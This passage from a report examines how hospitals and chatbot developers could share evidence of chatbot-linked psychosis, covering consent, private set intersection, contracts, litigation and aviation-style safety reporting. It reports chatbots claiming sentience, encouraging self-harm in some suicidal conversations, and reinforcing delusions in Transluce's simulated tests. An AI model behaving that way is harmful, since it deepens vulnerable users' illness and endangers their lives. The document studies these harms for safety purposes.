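- Heavy use may be a symptom of psychosis. Sleeplessness and strange beliefs should then come first, and the messages should multiply afterwards.
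- The chatbot may bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, as lack of sleep and some drugs can. Heavy use should then come first, in a person with no earlier signs of illness.
- The chatbot may worsen an illness to which the person was already prone, so that it starts sooner or becomes more severe. The record should then show some earlier signs or risk factors, and the decline should follow the heavy use.

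A timeline can be evidence against one of these possibilities, but it can't prove another. If Anna's marriage broke up in December, that could have both kept her awake and led her to use the chatbot for company. Psychosis often builds up for months before anyone sees a doctor, so the date in the hospital record is usually too late, and the first signs may be in the chat log. The second possibility is even harder to separate from the third, because nobody can observe whether Anna would have become ill without the chatbot. Researchers would have to compare many patients with people who used the chatbot just as heavily and stayed well, and only the developer has a list of those people.

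### When patients donate their chats

The simplest way to get both the chat logs and the hospital record is to ask the patient. Patients can download their conversations and give them to researchers, and the hospital can add their records if they sign an authorisation. Pierre and colleagues read one patient's chats alongside her treatment records in this way.

The largest published analysis of donated logs is the Stanford study by Moore and colleagues, which covers nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they recruited some participants through an online survey advertised in public announcements, on a private social media site and by word of mouth. Journalists referred some participants, and other logs came through the Human Line Project.

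The logs show what chatbots said in far more detail than any clinical note. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. The researchers read and confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The language model that did most of the labelling agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

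Researchers can also use logs to study how users and chatbots each contribute to a delusion. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports on later work with the same logs suggesting that users may do more to start a delusion in the moment, while the chatbot keeps it going over time. If so, a filter that only checks whether the chatbot introduced a false belief would miss much of the problem.

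Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses and no data on how their participants' health turned out, so they couldn't tell whether a particular kind of reply came before a decline. They also couldn't tell which model nine of the 19 participants had used, though the developer could have looked this up. They excluded logs without signs of delusions, so they had no comparison group.

A study that adds treatment records should fill some of these gaps. UCSF (2026) announced in January that its psychiatrists would work with Stanford scientists to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis, which companies could use to restrict access to a chatbot or to alert a child's parents. The study was due to start later in 2026, but there seems to have been no public news of its progress or results.

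The Human Line Project has a much larger collection, with almost 450 stories from 31 countries by June 2026. Most were about ChatGPT, and more came from men than from women. Etienne Brisson founded the project in Canada after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and began cutting off relatives. Brisson says only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusions began with someone looking for therapy. A hospital that asked patients only whether they used a chatbot for mental health support could miss most cases like these.

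These logs, like the project's 185 written reports, come from people who chose to report harm, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. Brisson also collects the stories to press for regulation. Donors have to be well enough to find their logs and willing to let strangers read them. A donor who first deletes the sexual or humiliating parts may remove what the researchers most need to see.

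Moore and colleagues therefore want developers to share anonymised cases from their own logs with independent researchers and public health authorities. They want these to include borderline cases in which nobody reported harm, since such cases could reveal early warning signs.

### Consent during psychosis

Doctors generally judge capacity for one decision at a time, so a patient with psychosis may be able to choose her medication but not be able to decide whether to share her chat logs. They check whether she understands what she is agreeing to, appreciates that it applies to her, can weigh it up, and can express a choice. Anna might meet most of these criteria in March, since she could repeat the consent form accurately and give a clear answer. But if she thinks the researchers want her logs so that they can start work on the water supply, she doesn't appreciate what she is agreeing to.

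Waiting until Anna recovers is fairer to her, but her chats may be deleted in the meantime. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, users can have their chats deleted from the company's systems within 30 days. If Anna deletes her account in March because she feels watched, or her sister deletes it to protect her, she may have no chats left to donate in May.

Researchers could handle this in two steps. While Anna is in hospital, someone who isn't treating her could suggest that she, or a relative with legal authority to act for her, download and keep a copy of her chat logs without anyone reading it. When she is better, the researchers could ask whether they may have the copy. They should ask her to explain the study in her own words, and warn her that rereading the conversations may be upsetting. She should also be able to withdraw later, since a patient who relapses may come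 to see the study as part of a plot. The researchers should tell her that she can't withdraw her consent for results they have already published.

One of the 19 people in the Stanford study died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The team accepted logs from relatives as well as users, and studies that rely on donated logs can include deaths only if relatives can donate. But relatives who read a log before handing it over learn what the person chose to tell a chatbot and not them. Some people would have wanted their relatives to read and share the log and some wouldn't, and a hospital can't ask them after they die.

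### Other people in the chats

Anna's log is also about her pupils, her head teacher and her sister's divorce. None of them agreed to take part in a study, and some of what she wrote about them in February may be false. An accusation that a neighbour was poisoning the reservoir could do damage if it leaked with the neighbour's name. In Europe, the GDPR protects these people's data as well as hers.

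The usual safeguard is to replace names with roles, such as "sister" or "colleague", before anyone reads the log. The Stanford team deidentified all 19 logs and will not release them in full. In logs this long, deidentification will still miss some names. If 500 of Anna's messages each included a name and a program removed 98% of those names, ten would remain. Researchers should therefore keep even a cleaned log in a closed system and show the developer only selected passages that someone has checked by hand.

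### Why scrambling email addresses fails

Only a small share of patients will ever donate their chat logs. To study the rest, the hospital and the developer would have to work out which patients are also users, most obviously by comparing email addresses.

Suppose the hospital doesn't want to send Anna's address. It can instead run the address through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters, and send the developer only that string. Nobody can run the formula backwards, and changing one letter of the address changes the whole string.

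But the developer can run every address it has through the same formula and look for a matching string. One graphics card can calculate billions of hashes a second, so checking 900 million users would take about a second. The developer then knows that the string belongs to Anna, just as if the hospital had sent her address. An outsider who stole the file could do the same with any large list of addresses. Adding a secret password to the formula would stop the outsider, but not the developer, which needs the password to make its own strings match. The hash also doesn't satisfy HIPAA's list method for deidentified data, because it is a code derived from information about the patient.

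### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two organisations find the names that appear on both of their lists without showing each other the rest. Each name is scrambled by both sides, each using its own secret number, and the result is the same whichever side goes first, so matching names can be found by comparing the scrambled versions.

In this small example, the hospital's list has Anna, Ben and Carla, and the developer's has Anna, David and Ella. The hospital's secret number is 3 and the developer's is 5. To scramble a number, each side raises it to the power of that side's secret number, divides the result by 107 and keeps the remainder.

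1. Both sides use the same public method to turn names into numbers. Anna becomes 25.
2. The hospital scrambles its three numbers and sends the results. For Anna, 25³ is 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 3.
3. The developer scrambles the hospital's numbers again with its own secret and returns them in the same order. It also scrambles its own three users once and sends those in random order.
4. The hospital scrambles the developer's three numbers again with its secret.
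5. The hospital now has six numbers that both sides have scrambled, and looks for any that appear on both lists.

| List | Name | Number | Scrambled once | Scrambled by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Anna | 25 | 3 | **29** |
| Hospital | Ben | 61 | 34 | 14 |
| Hospital | Carla | 88 | 96 | 91 |
| Developer | Anna | 25 | 56 | **29** |
| Developer | David | 52 | 76 | 62 |
| Developer | Ella | 70 | 68 | 66 |

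Anna comes out as 29 both times because, for any number *x* and secrets *a* and *b*,

$$(x^a)^b = x^{ab} = (x^b)^a$$

and keeping only the remainder doesn't change this. The hospital knows that the first 29 is Anna's, because the developer kept its list in order. So the hospital learns that Anna has an account, and that the developer has two other users about whom it learns nothing. The developer learns only that the hospital sent three names.

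With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers so large that no existing computer can do that. The developer would also have to send one number for every user. At 32 bytes each, the numbers for 900 million users would take up about 29 gigabytes, which is manageable.

### Releasing only a total

A small change also keeps the hospital from learning that Anna is the match. If the developer shuffles the hospital's numbers before returning them, the hospital can see only that there is one match.

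The developer can also attach a number to each of its users, encrypted so that the hospital can add the numbers together without reading them. The hospital adds up the numbers for the matched users and sends back the encrypted total, which only the developer can decrypt. Google has used this method with advertisers to find out how much people who saw an advert went on to spend.

This would let a developer test its flagging system. Suppose the hospitals in a network list the patients who came in with psychosis in March. The developer attaches a 1 to each account that its system flagged in February and a 0 to every other account. If 40 patients match accounts and the numbers attached to those accounts add up to 30, the system had flagged 75% of the matched patients beforehand. The developer gets its recall figure without being told which of its users were in hospital.

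To answer other questions, the developer could attach different figures for each person, such as the number of messages they sent each month, a 1 if they were using a particular model version, or the number of replies that a classifier had labelled as agreeing with a delusion. More elaborate methods can calculate averages from both sides' data, such as the average time between the start of heavy use and the first symptoms. But these totals and averages don't include the chatbot's words, so someone still has to read some logs to learn what a model said to a person who became ill. Those logs should come from patients who agreed to have them read.

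### What a match gives away

Who receives the list of matches matters more than the mathematics used to produce it. If the developer receives it, it learns that each person listed is a psychiatric patient, and it already has that person's conversations. It might restrict a patient's account without telling her why. Its lawyers might also be interested in the list, since the patients on it could sue. If the hospital receives the list, it may learn that a patient uses a companion app she had kept to herself. This is a less serious disclosure, but the information is still private.

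| Design | What the hospital learns | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| The patient donates her log to the hospital | Everything in the log | Nothing from the hospital |
| The hospital sends hashed email addresses | Whatever the developer tells it | Which of its users are patients |
| Private matching, hospital gets the matches | Which of its patients have accounts | How many names the hospital sent |
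| Private matching, developer gets the matches | How many users the developer listed | Which of its users are patients |
| Private matching, total only | How many patients matched | The total for all the matches |

Even a total can expose someone if the overlap is very small. If Anna were the only match and the total for February were 4,312 messages, the developer could search for an account that sent 4,312 messages that month. The hospital should therefore refuse to return a total for fewer than, say, 20 matches. It should also refuse to repeat a query with one patient removed because, as in secure aggregation, the difference between the two totals would reveal that patient's count.

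Requiring a minimum number of matches doesn't stop a developer from cheating to learn whether one person was a patient. It could attach a 1 to Anna's account and a 0 to the other 900 million. The total would then be 1 if she was a patient and 0 if she wasn't, however many other people matched. Adding random noise to the total would make it harder to tell which, and an auditor could check the figures before the developer encrypts them. Without either safeguard, the hospital has to trust the developer to submit honest figures. The hospital can also cheat, by listing people who aren't its patients to find out whether they have accounts.

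The hospital would still need a legal ground for sharing the data. Because it starts from identifiable records, it would probably need the patients' signed permission or a review board's waiver.

### How missed matches shrink a study

Private matching finds only exact matches. If Anna gave the hospital her school email address and signed up for the chatbot with a personal one, she appears to have no account. When a harm is rare, even a few missed matches can be a large share of the cases.

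Suppose a hospital network has records on two million psychiatric patients. If 0.013% of them have chatbot-related psychosis, the share that Psychiatric News reported for Vanderbilt, the network has 260 cases. The other shares in this table are invented.

| Condition | Share who meet it | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis related to chatbots | – | 260 |
| Used this developer's chatbot | 60% | 156 |
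| Gave the hospital an email address | 80% | 125 |
| Used the same address for the chatbot | 60% | 75 |
| Had not deleted the chats | 90% | 67 |
| Agreed to take part, if the study needs consent | 40% | 27 |

If the flagging system had caught 75% of these patients, a study of all 156 users would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. With 67 users the margin would be about 10 points, and with 27 about 16. The network would need nearly 12 million patients instead of two million to match the precision of 156 cases while asking for consent.

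Missed matches can also hide a harm altogether. Suppose 60% of patients with psychosis have a chatbot account, compared with 40% of other patients. If matching finds half of the accounts in both groups, the measured rates will be 30% and 20%, and the difference will shrink from 20 points to 10. If patients with psychosis are warier and more often use a separate address, matching might find only a third of their accounts. The measured rate would then be 20% in both groups, and the study would find no difference.

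False matches can also occur, for instance when a teenager uses a parent's account. Hospitals could avoid most of these errors by asking patients which address they use for their chatbot. But a hospital that can ask for the address can usually ask for permission too, so private matching is most valuable for large searches of old records, where asking every patient is impractical.

### When patients connect their own records

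Matching is unnecessary if the patient connects her medical record to her chatbot account. OpenAI introduced this feature to a limited group in January 2026 and opened it to adult users in the United States in July. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), these users can link records from supported American hospital systems and data from Apple Health. If Anna used ChatGPT and had connected her Dayton hospital records before she fell ill, a new prescription for an antipsychotic drug could have appeared in the account where she had been writing about the water supply. OpenAI would then have dated records of both her chats and the prescription.

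OpenAI has already changed its rules on using connected records once. In July it stated that it would not train its models on these records, or on conversations that used them, whatever setting the user had chosen. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, still rules out training on the synced records, but it now allows conversations that refer to them to be used "to improve our models", depending on the user's settings. Under this notice, OpenAI would not train on Anna's prescription record, but it might train on a chat in which she discussed the drug.

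The notice doesn't mention research, though it supplements a more general privacy policy. It does let OpenAI use health information to protect its users' safety, and the company could argue that this covers checking whether a model made people ill. That would be a broad reading, and someone who connected her record to understand a blood test may not expect it. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before it uses connected records to personalise a reply, but granting that permission doesn't mean agreeing to take part in a study. OpenAI would get much clearer consent by asking users separately about safety research and letting them refuse without losing the service.

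Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, warned in January that a record loses its HIPAA protection when a patient shares it with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI can change its terms at any time (EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026)). The November notice suggests that her concern was justified. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, adds in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* that a patient who uploads everything shares records a doctor would leave out, such as a psychiatric record from ten years ago when the referral is to a surgeon for a breast mass.

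Connected records would have the same gaps as donated logs. OpenAI also deletes synced data within 30 days when a user disconnects, and the company would be studying its own product. Cohen contrasts this with All of Us, an American government programme that collects health and genetic data from hundreds of thousands of volunteers under transparent terms. He points out that a company has no obligation to share what it learns with the public. If OpenAI found in these records that one of its models had made people ill, the hospitals that treated them might never find out.

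## Contracts, intermediaries and control of the shared data

A hospital can require a developer to report how it uses the hospital's evidence, if they agree on this beforehand. The hospital can also choose who will hold the data. Suppose the Dayton hospital has 14 patients like Anna Keller and wants the chatbot's developer to learn from their cases. It has four main options.

| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who may ask questions | Who can stop the flow |
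|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer has a copy | The developer, within the contract | The hospital, but only for data it hasn't sent yet |
| University in the middle | The university | Its researchers, who may take suggestions from the developer | The hospital, the university or its ethics board |
| Independent intermediary | The intermediary | Whoever the two sides have agreed on | Either side, or the intermediary |
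| Public body with a secure research room | The public body | Anyone whose application it approves | The public body, and patients who opt out |

A direct contract is the quickest arrangement, because the developer's engineers can call Anna's psychiatrist. The hospital could also keep the records and run the developer's questions on them itself, as Anthropic did with its chat logs for outside researchers. But every hospital would need a contract with every developer, so a hundred hospitals and five developers would need 500 contracts, compared with 105 if they all signed with one intermediary.

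Universities already have ethics boards and researchers who are used to patient records. OpenAI worked with one in autumn 2024, when its safety researchers and a team at MIT analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this doesn't show that heavy use caused them.

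With hospital records, the university would also have to control who sees the data. Johns Hopkins University's *Data Use and Confidentiality Agreement* (2021), for example, makes a collection of deidentified social media posts available only for a particular research competition. The weakness of relying on a university is that academics need results they can publish, so they may have little interest in another case of a known fault.

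A public body is the hardest of the four for a developer to influence. The European Health Data Space will use public bodies in this role from 2029. In the United States, the nearest equivalent is probably the data archive of the National Institute of Mental Health, which holds data from research studies. Contributors sign a submission agreement (NIMH, 2026) and users sign a separate certification, so the two sides need no contract with each other. The certification binds the researcher's institution as well as the researcher, so a company could not blame a breach on one engineer. But public bodies are slow. A European access body may take six months to decide on an application, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

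### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce

The nearest working example of an independent intermediary is Transluce, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco that studies how AI models behave. In August 2026 it published tests of 77 model variants using 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. To make these users realistic, Transluce needed to know how people in distress talk to chatbots. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns instead of the conversations.

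Transluce has also released MHUsage, a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. The main protection for those people is that the developers searched the chats themselves and passed on only patterns. The more than 50,000 full transcripts that Transluce published are all conversations with invented users, so outsiders have to trust the developers' descriptions of what real users wrote.

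Google DeepMind did not supply usage patterns, but all three companies gave Transluce special access to compare their consumer apps with the versions that software developers use, which most evaluators test. The consumer apps showed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

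More than 30 clinical experts helped to define the 14 behaviours that Transluce measured. Clinicians understand well how half of these affect people in crisis. The effects of the other half, such as helping with a story that may be about the user's own suicide, are less clear. Hospital cases could help determine which of these are harmful, but the project was not set up to receive any. Its evidence came from the developers, and Anna's psychiatrist would have had no way to add to it.

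Transluce also published a template of the legal agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hospital lawyers could start from this template, although they would have to add terms for patient records. The wording matters because such agreements can override an evaluator's own rules. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce decides case by case whether to publish a flaw related to mental health and whether to warn the developer first. But the policy also allows that a binding agreement, such as a non-disclosure agreement, may prevent Transluce from following these practices.

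An intermediary's income can also affect its independence. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The companies gave it no money, and Transluce has never carried out a paid evaluation. It also bars staff from evaluating a company in which they have a significant financial interest. These are good safeguards, but an organisation may still go easier on a company whose staff provide nearly a third of its income.

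AVERI, another organisation that audits AI companies, refuses cash from those companies and their executives but accepts free use of their models. It recently took part in an audit involving Google DeepMind that used a secure enclave, a closed computer system for examining confidential material. AVERI took no payment, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Its head, Miles Brundage, has suggested that the industry could pay for audits through a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they assess. A common fund would also suit reviews of hospital evidence, because no single developer could punish reviewers for an unwelcome finding by withdrawing its money.

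### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The best-known direct contract between a hospital and an AI developer got the hospital into trouble. In 2015, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began giving DeepMind, a Google company, the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. (The app relied on a standard formula and not on AI.)

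The British data protection regulator, the ICO, ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the law. The trust had not told patients enough about the project, and patients would not reasonably have expected their records to be used this way. The regulator was also not persuaded that testing an app for one condition required 1.6 million records.

The trust had relied on patients' implied consent to the use of their records in their own care. Implied consent might justify alerting a doctor to a patient's failing kidneys, but it did not cover testing the software before doctors used it. A hospital sharing evidence about chatbots could easily make both mistakes. It might send a developer its whole psychiatric database so the developer can look for the 14 cases, or describe the purpose as "improving safety", which could cover almost anything.

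The ICO took action against the hospital trust, which was legally responsible for the data, and not against DeepMind. It imposed no fine, but the trust had to establish a proper legal basis for its arrangements and pay for an independent audit. In 2018 the law firm Linklaters, which did the audit, concluded that the trust's use of Streams was by then lawful.

Later that year DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. DeepMind had earlier promised never to connect patient data with Google accounts or products, and critics saw the move as a betrayal. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data. The Royal Free agreed to transfer its contract to Google in 2019, and in 2021 Google decided to retire the app.

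Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024. Because he was suing for everyone, he could rely only on circumstances they all shared, and some had lost too little privacy to be owed damages.

### What the contract should require

A contract for sharing evidence of harm from a chatbot needs stricter terms than the contract for Streams, which was a tool for the hospital's own doctors. It has to protect patients from a company that may already hold their conversations.

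The contract should forbid the developer to train models on the data, because the developer can't remove a record from a trained model. It should also forbid staff to read records for general product work. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. But the contract must allow the uses the hospital wants, such as writing a test based on Anna's case, because the developer needs them to fix the problem.

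A ban on re-identification stops the developer from searching its accounts for Anna. The contract should also cover accidental recognition, because an engineer who once reviewed a strange chat about Dayton's water supply may realize whose record it is. It should require the engineer to tell the hospital, stop working on that case and leave the account alone. The contract can make an exception if Anna has agreed to let the developer find her account.

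Contracts should separately ban the use of shared data for marketing, such as using a patient's symptoms to decide who sees an advert for sleeping pills. Companies have used health data for marketing before, and *ai therapy apps and your privacy* (Moen, 2026) lists Federal Trade Commission orders against GoodRx, Cerebral and BetterHelp. ChatGPT now carries advertisements, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI researcher quits warns its unprecedented archive of human candor is dangerous* reports that Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned that the company could target them using what people have confided to the chatbot.

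The contract should require the developer to delete the data by a fixed date, including backups and any copies it gave to contractors. Otherwise the records may stay on its computers long after the people who knew about the agreement have left. A court can still override this requirement by ordering the developer to preserve evidence. From May to September 2025, the court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI required the company to keep chats that users had deleted.

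The hospital can't see whether the developer keeps these promises, so it needs the right to audit the developer. The developer should log every time someone opens a record, and an outside auditor should be able to check the log at any time. At the Royal Free, the audit came only after the regulator had found a breach.

None of these terms obliges the developer to do anything about the harm, so the contract should also name someone to receive reports and set a deadline for the reply, perhaps 60 days. The reply should say whether the developer could reproduce the fault, in which model versions, what it changed, and how it tested the change. The developer may change nothing if it gives reasons. Without a named recipient, a warning can easily fail to reach anyone who would act on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that one of the first signs that ChatGPT was destabilising some users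 was a large number of puzzling emails sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders in March 2025.

Finally, the hospital should keep the right to publish. A developer that can veto publication could collect evidence of the same fault from twenty hospitals while each thinks its case is the only one. The research organisation FAR.AI states in *We are committed to transparency* that it has turned down contracts restricting its right to publish. It may withhold a finding to prevent clear harm, for example until a developer has patched a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from competitive damage. This rule is sensible for hospitals too, though they would also need to protect patients' privacy.

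### When the developer is being sued

Hospitals and developers find it harder to agree on these terms when patients or their families are suing the developer. OpenAI, Google and others face lawsuits over people who killed themselves after discussing suicide with a chatbot.

A hospital's report can become evidence against the developer. Suppose the Dayton hospital warns the developer in a letter in June that a model encourages delusions, and another user falls ill in September. That user's lawyers can demand the letter and use it to argue that the developer knew of the danger. The developer's own lawyers may therefore prefer that it not receive such letters.

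Replying to the hospital also carries a legal risk for the developer. American federal courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof that a product was defective, because that would discourage companies from making repairs. But California's Supreme Court decided in *Ault v International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of this rule doesn't apply to strict liability, under which a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. A court in California has combined the ChatGPT mental health cases, and a letter telling the hospital what the developer changed could be shown to a jury there.

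The developer could also use the data against the patient. If Anna sues, the developer will look for other causes of her psychosis, and a record sent for safety work might mention earlier depression or a family history of mental illness. The developer's lawyers could probably subpoena the relevant records anyway, but a protective order could then limit how they use them. The contract should bar the developer's legal department from accessing the hospital's data and forbid the company from using the data against any patient.

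A private contract can't override a court order. If a university holds the data for research, it can get stronger protection from a Certificate of Confidentiality, which the US National Institutes of Health issues. The certificate forbids researchers to hand over identifiable data in legal proceedings unless the participant consents. The certificate doesn't cover ordinary fault reports that aren't research.

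OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) promises to handle such cases with care, transparency and respect. OpenAI published it while defending a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he killed himself. OpenAI argued that the parents had quoted his chats selectively and that the court needed the full picture, including "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. In December 2025, it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that OpenAI would seek only information relevant to the case.

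Critics doubt that OpenAI has lived up to these principles. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that the company had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial, along with videos, photographs and eulogies. The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment". One of them, Jay Edelson, later objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for breaking its terms of use. In another case, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, alleges that OpenAI refused to hand over the son's complete chats.

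OpenAI has a right to defend itself, and a teenager's history is relevant to what caused his death. But a hospital should assume that a developer facing a large claim will use any information it lawfully holds.

The hospital has its own legal reasons to be careful about what it reports. If it discharged Anna too early, or if nobody asked about the chatbot when she first came to the emergency department, its report might help her sue the hospital. The developer might also argue that the hospital should share the blame. Hospital lawyers may therefore remove the most useful details or advise against reporting, unless the report goes through a protected channel such as a patient safety organisation (ECRI runs one).

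### When the holder of the data fails

Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that had faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Its users' conversations were among the assets it could sell. TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general objected to the sale of these conversations (*42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026).

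In early December a buyer won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's statement, says the service will continue and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. If the court approves the sale, adult users will have to trust a company they did not choose with what they confided on the platform.

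American bankruptcy law gives customers some protection. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids it to transfer their personal information, it needs the court's specific approval to sell that information, and an independent ombudsman may advise the court on privacy. But the protection covers only information that people gave the company to get a product or service. Anna's hospital record would have come from the hospital, so it probably wouldn't qualify.

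American courts often refuse to enforce clauses that end a contract when one party goes bankrupt, so such a clause may not protect the data if the developer does. The contract should state that the hospital still owns the data and that no buyer may have them, but it is safer to let the developer's researchers work only in someone else's secure system, so that the developer never has a copy to sell. Intermediaries can fail too, especially small ones funded by donations, so the hospital should settle in advance whether the intermediary would then destroy the data or transfer them to another body.

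### Whether developers can act on what they receive

Even a willing developer needs enough staff to handle the reports. Vanderbilt's psychiatrists found 28 cases in 40 months, so a hundred hospitals reporting at the same rate would send about 70 a month. That is a small number for a company whose chatbot has more than a billion weekly users (OpenAI, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). Reading the patients' chats as well, if they agree, would take much more work. Seventy logs of the average length in the study by Moore and colleagues would contain 1.4 million messages. At five seconds a message, reading that many each month would take about 12 full-time staff.

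The OpenAI team that Pulitzer Center described could not keep up with disturbing chats, so it did not have that time. But twelve more salaries would be a minor expense for OpenAI, and a language model could first pick out the passages worth reading.

OpenAI has people who act on individual chats. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), but gave no breakdown. Since May 2026, a small team of trained employees has also read chats that software flags for possible self-harm before the company alerts the contact a user has named, according to Web Sage Education's *When the Chat Window Watches Back*. These staff deal with people in immediate danger, but a hospital's report usually arrives after the crisis and has to reach the engineers who can change the model.

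The evidence that those engineers can act is better. The newer models in Transluce's tests reinforced delusions much less often than the older ones, and OpenAI built its own test, MentalHealthBench, with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. An engineer who received Anna's case could add a similar conversation to such a test within days. The developer would need the hospitals' help again to find out whether a resulting change to the model kept anyone out of hospital.

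So far, OpenAI has mostly paid for outside knowledge through research grants. Its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million in total for datasets, tests and insights that could inform the company's safety work, and drew more than 1,000 applications. The grants may produce useful research, but a one-off call for proposals doesn't give hospitals a permanent place to send cases.

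OpenAI is also working with the American Psychological Association on materials to help clinicians recognise and treat unhealthy chatbot use, as it announced in *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). The plans mainly involve giving clinicians guidance, but adding a form for reporting cases back would be a fairly small step.

A developer may also know what to change but be reluctant to do it. In the MIT study, the heaviest users had the worst outcomes, so a hospital might reasonably ask for limits on very long sessions. The developer could lose some of its most devoted customers if it agreed. A contract can require the developer to explain its decision, but few developers would sign one that let the hospital decide.

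## Confidential reporting through a neutral body, in aviation and in hospitals

A hospital's lawyers may advise against reporting a case like Anna Keller's, because her lawyers could use the report against the hospital. American pilots in the 1970s also had reason to keep quiet about their mistakes, since the regulator that needed to hear about them could punish the pilots.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

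The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, decided to collect reports of such near misses and asked NASA, the space agency, to run the system. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA as explaining that its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting" it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

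### What happens to a pilot's report

Suppose a pilot taxiing in the rain at Los Angeles misses the painted X on a closed piece of pavement and starts to turn onto it. He stops in time and reports the mistake to NASA that evening. The top of the form, the identification strip, has his name and contact details, and the rest is his account. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

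1. Two analysts read the report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics.
2. If other crews could make the same mistake, NASA sends an alert, without the pilot's name, to an organisation that can fix the problem.
3. An analyst may phone the pilot to clear up anything that his account leaves unclear.
4. NASA removes everything that could identify him and returns the strip with a date stamp, which proves that he reported.
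5. The analysts combine his report with any others about the same event. They add some of these records to a public database, and NASA destroys the original reports.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so it depends on the recipients of its alerts to act. In 2023, it sent an alert about the X marking an area not in use at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that it would repaint the X larger and closer to the runway edge so that nobody would think the area was in use. Another alert that year was about a navigation beacon where the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed planes circling in different directions. The FAA found the error and arranged to correct the charts.

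The FAA may not use the pilot's report to punish him. If it learns of his mistake another way, such as from the control tower, it can still find that he broke a rule. But it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets the four conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The mistake must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a sign that he is unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found him in violation in the previous five years. He must also prove that he reported the mistake within 10 days, which he can do with the returned strip.

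NASA does not protect reports of crimes or accidents. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), with the names still attached. The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA began running it.

People in aviation evidently trust the arrangement, since the number of reports NASA received rose from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. A hundred hospitals might send about 70 cases a month involving chatbots, which would need far fewer people to read them.

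### How rival airlines share flight data

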